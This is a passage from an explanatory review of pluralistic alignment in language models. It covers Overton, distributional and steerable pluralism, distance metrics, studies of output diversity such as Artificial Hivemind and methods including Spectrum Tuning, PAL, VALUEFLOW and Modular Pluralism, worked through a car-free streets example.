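Every method so far relies on someone's choice of which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues concede that panels of expert annotators may not scale. OvertonBench relies on about 60 Americans per question, and Fu and colleagues rely on lists that GPT-4 wrote. Critics can fairly object that a developer who makes this choice controls which opinions users encounter, and that the word "reasonable" makes the choice look impartial.

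Sorensen and colleagues suggest simulating an Overton window by sampling many responses from a model, then training the model to combine them. The result can include only what the model will write. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) mapped the political positions that various models would argue for. Most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that are economically right-wing and socially liberal, but most would argue for fairly extreme left-liberal ones. Some refusals may be deliberate and justified, but support for free markets and personal freedom is well within ordinary politics, and a window built from these models' output would probably omit it.

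Surveys are a better basis, but researchers must decide whom to survey. Under their criteria, Wu and Bodhwani found only four works that tested Overton pluralism against human views, and none of the four did so separately for countries or for groups within a population. They propose asking several well-sampled groups the same question and recording which views each group considers relevant or defensible. Developers could then see which views nearly everyone finds reasonable and which only some people do.

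Their proposal also distinguishes agreeing with a statement from finding it reasonable, whereas OvertonBench participants voted only on whether they agreed. In the street example, only 20% of residents want no change, but most of the others might consider that position reasonable. Another view could have the same support but seem indefensible to everyone else. A poll on reasonableness, which Sorensen and colleagues list as one way to filter answers, would tell these cases apart. It would also give the majority some power to exclude a minority's view, so a developer would still have to decide how much disapproval should rule a view out.

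These replies let outsiders examine the choice of window. A developer can publish the survey, the groups and the threshold, and critics can recompute the scores with different ones. This doesn't make the window neutral, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that pluralism may never be completely neutral.

### False balance

False balance is a routine risk for an Overton-pluralistic model because the definition covers only whether an answer is in the window, not how much emphasis it should get. Recall and precision don't measure emphasis either. If the window consists of answers A, B and C, a response could give one sentence each to A and B and three paragraphs to C, and still score 1 on both.

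Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers include the support or certainty for each answer in the model's response. A resident who asks about car-free streets would then still see every view, but would also see that only 20% of the city wants no change.

A response may need to report both how many people hold a view and how strong the evidence for it is. On whether to make streets car-free, the share of residents who hold each view is relevant. If a quarter of the public rejects a well-established finding, giving only the 25% figure would make the rejection look more credible than it is, so the response also has to explain how strong the evidence is. A belief that the evidence has refuted is better left out of the range of reasonable answers and mentioned, if at all, as a common error.

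Getting the numbers right is harder. A city that has run a survey can supply them, but most users' questions have no survey behind them. Sorensen and colleagues note that current models are poor at expressing such figures, and Kaleido's relevance scores were a weak guide to them. An invented percentage could mislead users more than no percentage. Rougher wording, such as "most economists" or "a small minority", would be safer where the model can give only a rough estimate.

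Neither OvertonBench nor the training method of Fu and colleagues rewards a model for stating how much support each view has. The weighted OvertonScore gives more credit for covering the views of larger groups, but it does not check whether the response conveys how large those groups are. A developer who optimised for either measure would have no incentive to prevent false balance.

### The need for long answers

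An Overton-pluralistic response includes several answers, so it is unsuitable when a model must reply in one word or choose one option. In conversation, it may also be longer than users who want a quick recommendation will read. When Fu and colleagues instructed GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, to cover many perspectives, its responses averaged 897 tokens, or several hundred words.

The reinforcement learning results suggest that coverage does not require this much text. The trained models' summaries averaged between 314 and 349 tokens, not counting the list of perspectives that the model writes before the summary. Users would see that list unless the developer hid it, and even then the developer would pay for the computation to generate it.

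Good summarising can't entirely remove the conflict between covering every view and keeping the response short. On whether the government should fire large numbers of its workers, OvertonBench found 19 groups of opinion, and a response that presented each one fairly would be as long as an essay. A developer can merge neighbouring views, raise the threshold of support or cover the rarest views in one sentence. Each of these shortens the response by leaving out a distinction that somebody cares about. If there is room for only three views, the developer has to choose the three that best represent the population, which is the kind of problem that voting theorists study as multiwinner voting.

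## Distributional pluralism: answering in the proportions of a population

Unlike an Overton-pluralistic model, a distributionally pluralistic one can give a single view each time, and the other views appear only over many responses. Sorensen and colleagues define this form relative to a population G: for any prompt x, the model is as likely to give a response y as the population is. In symbols,

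P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x)

where the left side is the model's probability of giving y and the right side is the share of the population who would give it. Researchers can only estimate that share, usually from a survey, so Wu and Bodhwani write "approximately equal" in place of the equals sign and note that the target itself is uncertain.

Sorensen and colleagues consider this form crucial wherever a model stands in for a population. A social scientist might test a questionnaire on a language model before paying for a real survey, or use one to simulate the residents of a town. If every simulated person held the same opinion, the scientist would learn little from either.

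### Measuring the distance

In the street example, 45% of residents favor broad expansion (A), 35% favor expansion with exemptions (B) and 20% favor no change (C). To compare a model with the residents, researchers need to know how often it gives each answer. They can ask it the question many times and count the answers. If the question is multiple-choice, they can instead read the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter.

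A common measure of the gap is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let P be the residents' shares, Q the model's shares, and R the average of the two, (P + Q)/2. Then

distance(P, Q) = √[ ½ KL(P ‖ R) + ½ KL(Q ‖ R) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the RLHF objective. KL(P ‖ R) is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's share in P times the logarithm of the ratio of its share in P to its share in R. With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon distance runs from 0, for identical shares, to 1, for no answers in common.

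Take a model that always answers B. Its shares are 0, 1 and 0, so the averages in R are 0.225, 0.675 and 0.1.

KL(P ‖ R) = 0.45 log₂(0.45/0.225) + 0.35 log₂(0.35/0.675) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.318

KL(Q ‖ R) = 1 × log₂(1/0.675) ≈ 0.567

The average of the two is 0.443, and its square root is about 0.67. Some papers report the average itself, which is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

A model that always gives the most popular answer, A, is at distance 0.59, and one that gives each answer a third of the time is at 0.14. The second model scores far better, although it uses no information about the city. A low distance can therefore come from spreading answers evenly as well as from accurately reflecting what people think.

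The Jensen–Shannon distance also ignores that B is a compromise between A and C. Researchers who want to account for this use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move along a scale to turn one set of shares into the other. If A, B and C sit at positions 1, 2 and 3, the model that always answers B is 0.65 from the population and the model that always answers A is 0.75 from it, which reverses their order under the Jensen–Shannon distance.

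### Why training on text might preserve proportions

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. For each prediction it incurs a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that the people who write about car-free streets favour A, B and C in the proportions above. If a model gives the three answers the probabilities q(A), q(B) and q(C), its average penalty is

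−0.45 log q(A) − 0.35 log q(B) − 0.2 log q(C)

The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities are exactly 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. With base-2 logarithms, it is then 1.51, compared with 2.86 for a model that gave B 90% and the others 5% each. Training a model to minimise this penalty, known as cross-entropy, therefore pushes its probabilities towards the proportions in its data.

However, those are the proportions among writers. If cyclists write most of the posts about a city's streets, a perfectly trained model will reproduce the opinions of cyclists. Sorensen and colleagues therefore limit their hypothesis, that current alignment techniques can reduce distributional pluralism, to the population of internet users.

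Preference training instead optimizes for a high average reward, and a response earns the same reward however often the model gives it. With a low β, training can turn a modest majority among annotators into near-unanimity in the model's answers, as it did with Ana's 70% of the labels. Theorists call this preference collapse.

### The 2024 experiment

Sorensen and colleagues tested the hypothesis on pairs of models from before and after alignment. They used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues' collection of international survey questions, and the 120 statements of the Machine Personality Inventory. People rate how accurately each of these statements, such as "Make friends easily", describes them.

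A model that has only learned to predict text may not answer a multiple-choice question at all. The researchers therefore put a few worked examples in front of each question to show the format. They did this five times with randomly chosen answers in the examples, so that the examples would not favour any letter, and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to each option. These are the Jensen–Shannon distances from the human answers, averaged over questions:

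| Model pair | US opinion, before → after | Japanese opinion, before → after | Personality, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
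| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The distance grew in every case except GPT-3 on the personality questions. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 comparison. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 models, so they compared davinci-002 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and could not confirm that GPT-3.5 Turbo came from davinci-002.

Even before alignment, none of the models' answers were close to the public's. American and Japanese answers were 0.26 apart, and every model's answers were further from the American answers than that.

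Much of the change came from how concentrated the answers were. Entropy, which is higher when a distribution is more evenly spread, averaged 0.99 for American answers. For LLaMA2 13B it was 1.19 before alignment and 0.51 after, so the original model's answers were spread somewhat too evenly and the aligned model's were much too concentrated. The researchers also shuffled each model's probabilities among the options at random, which keeps the spread but changes which options the model favors. Shuffling increased the aligned model's distance from American answers from 0.53 to 0.67, so its answers contained some information about what Americans think. But the original model's distance with shuffled answers was 0.51, slightly closer to Americans than the aligned model with its answers intact.

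Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate the loss, because they force a model to pick one letter even if it would present both sides in prose. The tuned model that Lake and colleagues studied often presented both sides when it answered in prose.

### Which stage of training narrows the answers

The experiment cannot show that preference training was responsible, because the "after" models were trained in different ways. Alpaca and Tulu learned only from example answers, without human comparisons, and Tulu was still about as far from the public as the RLHF models were.

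In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated the effects of the post-training stages using Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release a copy from each stage. They generated 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. In the version built for reasoning, training on example answers removed 62% of the original diversity, and direct preference optimization (DPO) removed only another 4%. In the version built for ordinary instructions, the losses were 38% and 23%. Models trained directly with reinforcement learning, without either of these stages, kept 93% of the original diversity.

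Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to data. The reasoning version learned from answers written by two other models, while the instruction version learned from examples from more sources. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the data, because the instruction version started from the already narrowed reasoning version. Even so, it shows that examples from a few sources can reduce variety before a model is trained on anybody's preferences.

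Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss came from a narrower range of correct answers. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) similarly point out in *Narrowing the Horizon* that making text more accurate and less toxic reduces the range of likely outputs, and that this is not a problem in itself. Questions of value usually have no correct answer to converge on, though, and the reasoning version lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a dataset of conversations that includes contested topics.

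DPO can also shrink differences that its training data contain. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a dataset for aligning models with the values of different countries, reports that DPO moved models towards each country's profile but left the models more alike than the countries are.

### Artificial Hivemind and the missing human baseline

If each model favoured one answer but different models favoured different ones, the public as a whole would still encounter some variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested whether models differ in this way. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and put 100 of them to 25 models, 50 times each.

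Jiang and colleagues converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the similarity of every pair, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity among a model's own responses was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Of all 1,250 responses to a request, the 50 most alike came from about eight different models on average.

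They also collected 31,250 human judgments of responses, 25 for each item. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well where the 25 people disagreed. This matters because a reward model that arbitrarily scores one of several equally good answers highest will train a language model to give only that one.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that the original baseline for the similarity figures was too low. Jiang and colleagues had compared their results with pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1. But a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief are similar in topic, length and style, even though their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs like this typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8.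 The responses in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still a real effect, but it is much smaller than the first comparison suggests. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the responses appear to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models. The river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in 3%, and the rest used many other images, so there was no second large group. That one image dominated so heavily is, if anything, more striking than two equal groups would have been.

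This is a failure of distributional pluralism only if the models' proportions differ from people's, and neither study measured what people write. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. If nine in ten people would choose it, models that choose it nine times in ten match the population. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online but excluded the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

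Their study also suggests that part of the sameness is easy to change. When they asked 15 newer models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a labelling model could classify, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Karouzos and colleagues had concluded that developers cannot solve the problem through changes at the time of use alone, but they tested suppressing a model's reasoning, not asking for something unusual.

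### Comparing models with human writers

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (August 2026) compared models with humans on three other writing tasks. The human answers came from existing collections of uses for a rope, lists of ten unrelated words, and passages of Harry Potter fan fiction between 200 and 250 words long. They gave equivalent tasks to five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, at two levels of randomness.

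For each task, they randomly split the human responses into two halves and used one as the reference. They then measured what share of the reference a set of model responses covered, counting a human response as covered if at least one model response had a sufficiently similar embedding. They ran the same test on the other half, which contained as many responses as the model set, to see how much of the reference a new group of people would cover. They repeated this with 50 random splits.

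| Task | Average over models | Best model and setting | Other humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 35.2% | 62.2% | 88.9% |
| Ten unrelated words | 38.6% | 66.6% | 89.4% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 46.7% | 55.3% | 88.5% |

More than 90% of the model responses were close to something a person had written, so the models mostly gave plausible answers from a narrower range. They were more likely to match typical human responses than unusual ones. The fan fiction passages that the best model missed were about twice as likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter books (19% against 10%).

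Yang and colleagues pooled the stories from all ten combinations of model and randomness setting. These 20,000 stories still covered only 79% as much of the reference as 2,000 human passages did. This supports the main claim of *Artificial Hivemind*, that using several models does not restore the variety of several people, and adds the comparison with human writing that the earlier study lacked.

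The fan fiction result is the weakest of the three. The models wrote complete stories from a bare instruction, while the human texts were excerpts that fans had published for other fans, so some of the difference may come from the task. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and the study used one fixed prompt for each task.

More importantly, a model can give every view without giving each in the right proportion. In the street example, a model that answered A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each would give every resident's view within a few hundred responses, but its proportions would be badly wrong. The study therefore measures whether the whole range of views is present, which is necessary for distributional pluralism but not sufficient.

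### Spectrum Tuning

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no training method designed to bring a model's answers closer to a population's. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) introduced one, which uses the same kind of objective as next-word prediction but applies it to data chosen for its variety.

The data, called Spectrum Suite, come from more than 40 sources and make up more than 90 tasks. Many record how people differ, such as survey answers and ratings of chatbot responses. Others are collections of interchangeable texts, random draws from a known distribution, or problems that involve reasoning under uncertainty. Every task has the same format: a description, then a series of outputs, each with an input if it needs one. A hypothetical sequence for the city might run as follows:

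- Description: one resident's answers to a survey about transport.
- Input: Should the city expand car-free streets? Output: Yes, with exemptions.
- Input: Should parking in the centre cost more? Output: No.
- Further questions and answers from the same resident.

Training starts from a model that has learned only to predict text and makes one pass through the data. The examples within each sequence appear in random order, and the model is penalized only on its predictions of the outputs, not of the description or the inputs. When it predicts the first output, it has no information about this resident, so the best it can do over many residents is to give A, B and C probabilities that match their shares in the population. By the fifth or sixth output, it can lower its penalty by adjusting to the resident's earlier answers. The same training therefore teaches a model to match a population and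 to adapt to an individual. The researchers left out the description in a fifth of the sequences so that the model also had to learn from examples alone.

They trained models from three families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on seven datasets from sources not used in training. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence without the square root, so the figures are not comparable with those from the 2024 experiment.

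| Test | Original model | Ordinary instruction-tuned model | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Average of all seven datasets and three models | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

Spectrum Tuning did better than the original model on 10 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, about equally well on 10 and worse on one. So most of its large advantage over the instruction-tuned models comes from keeping what the original models could do. The gain in usability is larger than these results suggest, because the test measures only the relative probabilities of valid answers. The original models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, while the Spectrum-Tuned models put more than 90% on them.

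The method also produced more variety when there was no target distribution. On 22 tasks with many correct answers, the researchers generated 100 responses from a description alone and counted the different correct ones. Spectrum Tuning averaged 37, the instruction-tuned models 12 and the original models 6.

The method worked less well when the researchers trained models on tasks that test knowledge and ability, with an average divergence of 0.111, compared with 0.086 for an equally small sample of Spectrum Suite. Models trained on Spectrum Suite were more flexible, but they did worse than instruction-tuned models on general ability and often ignored requirements such as answering in five words. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that developers may have to keep one model for flexibility and another for general ability, or combine the two when generating a response.

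A more direct approach is to train on the survey shares themselves. Sorensen and colleagues proposed this in 2024 but doubted that it would carry over to new questions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried it with a Llama model of one billion parameters and about 1,500 questions on US opinion. The average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions outside the training set. Making the model's answers more random, by the amount that worked best on the training questions, gave a distance of 0.17. Added randomness evens out the probabilities of a model's answers but cannot change their order, so the further gain suggests that the model learned something about opinion. The training also had unpredictable side effects. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

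Other methods leave the model unchanged. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has one model write personas and their perspectives, then uses these to estimate the spread of opinion without survey data. Its estimates diverged from human answers 8% to 26% less than Modular Pluralism's did.

### Errors that cancel out

A model can match a population exactly and still be wrong about everyone in it. Wu and Bodhwani show this with a hypothetical question that has two answers and a population that consists of two equally large groups. In the first group 80% of people choose answer A, and in the second group 20% do. A model has them the wrong way round:

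| | People who choose A | Model's estimate | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Whole population | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The model overestimates support for A by 60 points in one group and underestimates it by 60 points in the other, and these errors cancel when the groups are combined. If each group were unanimous, the distance could be 1 for both groups and still 0 for the population.

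Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. A forecast of a city-wide referendum needs only the total. But a planner who asks the same model how drivers and non-drivers would each react to a policy would get the opposite of the truth, and couldn't detect the error from a perfect score for the city as a whole.

The remedy is to test each group separately, but this requires more data. In a survey of 1,000 residents, a group that makes up 5% of the city would contribute about 50 answers. If half of them choose A, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so researchers could miss a large gap between the model's answers and the group's true opinion. Dividing the group further, by age for instance, makes the target even less certain.

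### Objections to answering in proportion

A model that reproduces the opinions of a population also reproduces its worst ones. If 4% of residents think that drivers should ram the barriers around car-free streets, a distributionally pluralistic model recommends this in one response out of 25. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest restricting the model to a window of reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism. The developer would remove the offending answer and divide the remaining shares by 0.96 so that they add up to 100% again.

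This filter is a good solution for a chatbot that gives advice, though it again raises the question of who decides what is reasonable. It would ruin a simulated survey, because a researcher measuring support for violence needs the 4% included. A developer who applies the filter should no longer describe the model as matching the population.

Somebody also has to choose the population, and a general system such as ChatGPT has no obvious one. In the surveys that Durmus and colleagues used, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose a strong economy over a good democracy. A model that answered for both countries together might choose the economy 62% of the time if it weighted them equally, or about 54% if it weighted them by population. Either figure would misrepresent both countries. For many open-ended questions, there are no figures for any population.

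The objection is much weaker when the task specifies the population. A city council that wants to predict the response to a consultation has an obvious target population and can commission a survey to check the model's answers.

The most serious difficulty for everyday use is that each response gives the user only one view drawn from the distribution. A model that answers in the proportions of the city in effect picks a resident at random and repeats that person's view, which voting theorists call random dictatorship. A user who asks twice may get opposite advice, and neither response would show that the choice was random.

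A model that answers in proportion is also unlikely to give users answers they agree with. If the person asking is a random resident, its answer will match their view with probability 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.2², or 36.5%. A model that always answered A would match it 45% of the time. Proportional answers are fairer to the groups who prefer B and C, but only across many conversations, not in any individual user's experience.

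A model can avoid the lottery by stating each view's share of support, which Sorensen and colleagues also suggest as the remedy for false balance. Every user then receives the same information. Stating the shares may also be more accurate. Yang and colleagues report that Meister and colleagues found in 2025 that models generally describe a population's opinions better than they reproduce them through repeated answers. But even correct shares may be of little use to a resident with limited mobility who wants advice that starts from her own priorities, however few people in the city share them.

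## Steerable pluralism: answering from a requested perspective

A steerably pluralistic model would let that resident name her priorities and answer from them. Sorensen and colleagues call whatever she names a steering attribute. It can be a value, a school of thought such as utilitarianism, or a group of people with a shared culture, and several attributes can apply together. Given a list of attributes, a model is steerably pluralistic if, for every query x and every attribute a on the list, its response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a, meaning that the response is consistent with a or follows from it.

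A claim that a model is steerable means little without a list of the perspectives it can be steered toward. A model that can argue only from the positions of two political parties is fully steerable with respect to those two, but may be useless to people who support neither.

### How a changed answer can misrepresent people

Suppose that a model normally recommends A (broad expansion of car-free streets). When a user asks it to answer as a resident with limited mobility, it switches to C (no change), on the grounds that disabled people depend on their cars. Suppose 10% of the city's residents have limited mobility, and of these, 20% favour A, 55% favour B (expansion with exemptions) and 25% favour C. The requested perspective has changed the model's answer, but only a quarter of the group holds the new view.

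An instruction to prioritise access for people with limited mobility instead names a value, so a reader can judge the response by whether its argument starts from access. An instruction to answer as a member of the group makes the response a claim about real people, which only their own answers can confirm. Even B would misrepresent 45% of them. Sorensen and colleagues note that an ethical framework may leave only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while members of a population may still disagree, in which case a range of answers may be better. They suggest measuring faithfulness with human annotators or with a reward model for each attribute. Some benchmarks also test whether a model can move between trade-offs on request.

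### Personas and examples in the prompt

The simplest way to steer a model is to write the attribute into the prompt, often as a role to play, without changing the model's weights. In the few-shot version, the prompt also includes answers that people with the attribute gave to other questions, and the model continues the pattern.

When a prompt names only a role, the model fills in the rest from associations in its training data. This can cause mistakes like the switch to C, and Santurkar and colleagues found that such prompts helped only modestly. Examples add evidence about actual people, but someone has to collect and choose them. The survey *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) describes SPICA, a method that accounts for differences between groups when it selects examples. Simpler methods look only for examples that resemble the question. SPICA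 improved steering, but its developers tested it on only four demographic groups.

### PAL: learning where each user stands

A reward model can instead learn a user's preferences from that user's choices. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and tends to prefer whichever response is closer to it. If a is the user's ideal point and d is distance, then

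P(user prefers x to y) = h(d(y, a)² − d(x, a)²)

where h is an increasing function that turns the difference into a probability. If h is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a separate reward for each user, equal to minus the squared distance.

Learning a point from scratch for every user would require many comparisons from each. PAL therefore assumes that every ideal point is a mixture of K prototypes, p₁ to p_K, which all users share:

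a = w₁p₁ + … + w_Kp_K

The weights are the user's own. None is negative, and they add up to 1.

In a simplified version of the street example, A, B and C lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and the two prototypes are at 0 and 2. A resident with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 has her ideal point at 1.2. Her squared distances from A, B and C are 1.44, 0.04 and 0.64, so she ranks B first. With the logistic function, she would choose B over C 65% of the time and B over A 80% of the time. A resident with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has his ideal point at 0.2 and ranks A first.

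PAL learns these quantities in four steps:

1. A pretrained model converts each prompt and response into an embedding.
2. A small network learns to map the embeddings into a space where distances fit people's choices. It learns this map and the prototypes from everyone's comparisons.
3. During the same training, each user's comparisons determine that user's weights.
4. For a new user, the map and prototypes stay fixed, and PAL learns only the K weights.

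Chen and colleagues proved that, for a version of PAL with a linear map, once there are enough users, the number of comparisons needed from each grows with K and not with the much larger number of embedding coordinates. A developer could personalise responses by having a language model write several candidates and returning the one that the user's reward function scores highest, but the experiments measured only how well PAL predicts choices.

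The main test on text used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The best-performing variant of PAL lets the ideal depend on the prompt and measures similarity by angle. These are the shares of choices that each method predicted correctly:

| Method | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalised DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL, embedding model fixed | 79.5% | 74.7% |
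| PAL, embedding model retrained | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL had a 36-point advantage on new users, but it received ten comparisons from each of them, while personalised DPO treats all new users alike. The result usefully shows that a few comparisons are enough to infer a new user's preferences, but it does not show that PAL can predict the preferences of someone who has provided none.

The preferences were also artificial. The dataset assigns most users a preference for longer summaries and the rest a preference for shorter ones, so two prototypes describe everybody. Chen, Rege and colleagues' *PAL* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, used the labelers' own choices between summaries. Accuracy for users in the training data was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, so modelling differences between people barely helped.

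Chen and colleagues blame the data, because the labelers followed a strict rubric and the researchers who hired them kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough. In a dataset of preferences between images, people judging the same pair agreed 94% of the time. This explanation is plausible, but the model's accuracy was only 59%, where guessing would give 50%, so it may have been too weak to detect differences that were there. PAL's clearest successes are on disagreements that researchers put into the data. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports that leading reward models still struggle significantly with personalised preferences.

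Mixtures also limit whom PAL can represent. Suppose there were an answer D, a ban on cars everywhere in the city, at −1 on the line. A resident whose ideal is D would fall outside the range between the prototypes. The closest PAL could place him is 0, where it would predict that he prefers A. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest learning new prototypes as new users arrive.

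### VALUEFLOW: naming values and their strength

PAL's weights have no names, so a user can't use them to ask for a little more emphasis on safety. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, ICML 2026) lets the user specify values directly. A request pairs each value with an intensity, such as security at +2 and hedonism at −1. The response is faithful if it expresses each value at about the requested intensity.

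This requires a way to measure intensity. When Kim and colleagues asked several language models to rate how strongly a text supports a value, from −10 to 10, the models disagreed even about whether the text supported or opposed it in 48% of cases. Comparisons were more consistent, so the researchers built their scale from those:

1. For each value, they collected 10,000 texts and had language models judge, mostly in pairs, which text supports the value more.
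2. A statistical model that extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings turned the judgments into scores from −10 to 10.
3. To score a new response, a language model ranks it against five texts whose scores are known. It does this three times with different texts, and the response's position determines its score.

With ranking, the disagreement about direction fell to 29%, which is still high. In a check, 25 people's choices between two texts matched the order of the scores 85% of the time.

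The steering still relies mainly on prompts, which ask the model to respond as a person who, for instance, "strongly values" or "slightly rejects" something. Kim and colleagues also tried changing the model's internal activations, but this gave limited control. They tested 32 values on ten models, most from 2025, with 500 questions.

The models differed widely in how far their answers shifted when they were prompted to endorse or reject a value. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 shifted a long way in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted little, and on benevolence they stayed near their usual answers even when prompted to reject it strongly. The shift also depended on the value, since answers on conformity hardly changed in any model, and most models would express more hedonism on request but not much less.

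Steering models towards a combination of values was harder. The effects of two similar values roughly added up, but when two values were opposed, models tended to favour one at the other's expense. In tests with five values at once, the one set to +2 dominated. When asked to strongly support universalism and strongly reject the related value of benevolence, models moved only towards neutral on benevolence. A user with a mixed outlook may therefore get a response that reflects only her strongest value.

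Kim and colleagues also tested whether describing a group's values in the prompt represents the group better than only naming it. For 22 demographic groups in the US surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had used, they used 5% of the data to measure which values each group's answers expressed, and put this profile into the prompt. They measured accuracy by how often the model chose the group's most common answer. Compared with prompts that only named the group, profiles raised accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. Phi-4 improved by 13 points on religious groups but got slightly worse on groups defined by region, education or income. The profiles also contained survey information that the labels lacked, so part of the gain may come from having any data about the group.

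### Modular Pluralism: one system for all three forms

PAL and VALUEFLOW deal with steering. In 2024, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, in *Modular Pluralism*, had already combined all three forms in one system. They took Mistral 7B, a small open model, and trained six copies on news and social media from the political left, centre and right. A base model, which can be a closed one such as ChatGPT, uses these community models differently for each form:

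- **Overton:** all six community models comment on the question, and the base model summarises their comments in one response.
- **Steerable:** the base model selects the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and writes its response with that comment as a guide.
- **Distributional:** the base model gives probabilities for the possible answers six times, each time with a different comment in its prompt. The system then averages the results, weighting each community by its share of the population.

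For the city, suppose there are three community models, for cyclists (40% of residents), bus passengers (40%) and drivers (20%). If their comments lead the base model to give A a probability of 80%, 30% and 5%, the mixture gives A

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.45

which matches the residents. A developer who finds that wheelchair users are missing can add a model for them without retraining the base model. This is a smaller step than building a separate AI system for each group, an option that Conitzer and colleagues consider.

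In the original tests, Modular Pluralism did better than asking plain questions, instructing the model to reflect diverse views, or using only one community model. On US survey questions about particular groups, it chose the group's most common answer 56.4% of the time with ChatGPT and 50.8% with Llama 2 13B, compared with 53.1% and 45.6% for the best alternatives. It also reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance between its answers and national opinion by 15% on average. Adding a model trained on texts about Asian or African culture reduced the distance for countries in those regions by a further 5% to 7%.

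In one measurement, the final responses reflected only about half of the community models' comments, and a third of the responses' sentences contained material that was in none of the comments.

### What later tests found

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested Modular Pluralism on health questions, such as whether to refuse a vaccination. Its benchmark contains about 13,600 situations and 5,200 multiple-choice questions selected from existing datasets. All eight tuned models tested covered more of the relevant values when instructed to be pluralistic than when used with Modular Pluralism. Seven also did so when asked the question with no instruction. On steering, the instruction and the plain question were the two best methods for every model. Modular Pluralism did relatively better at matching distributions, where it was sometimes the best method.

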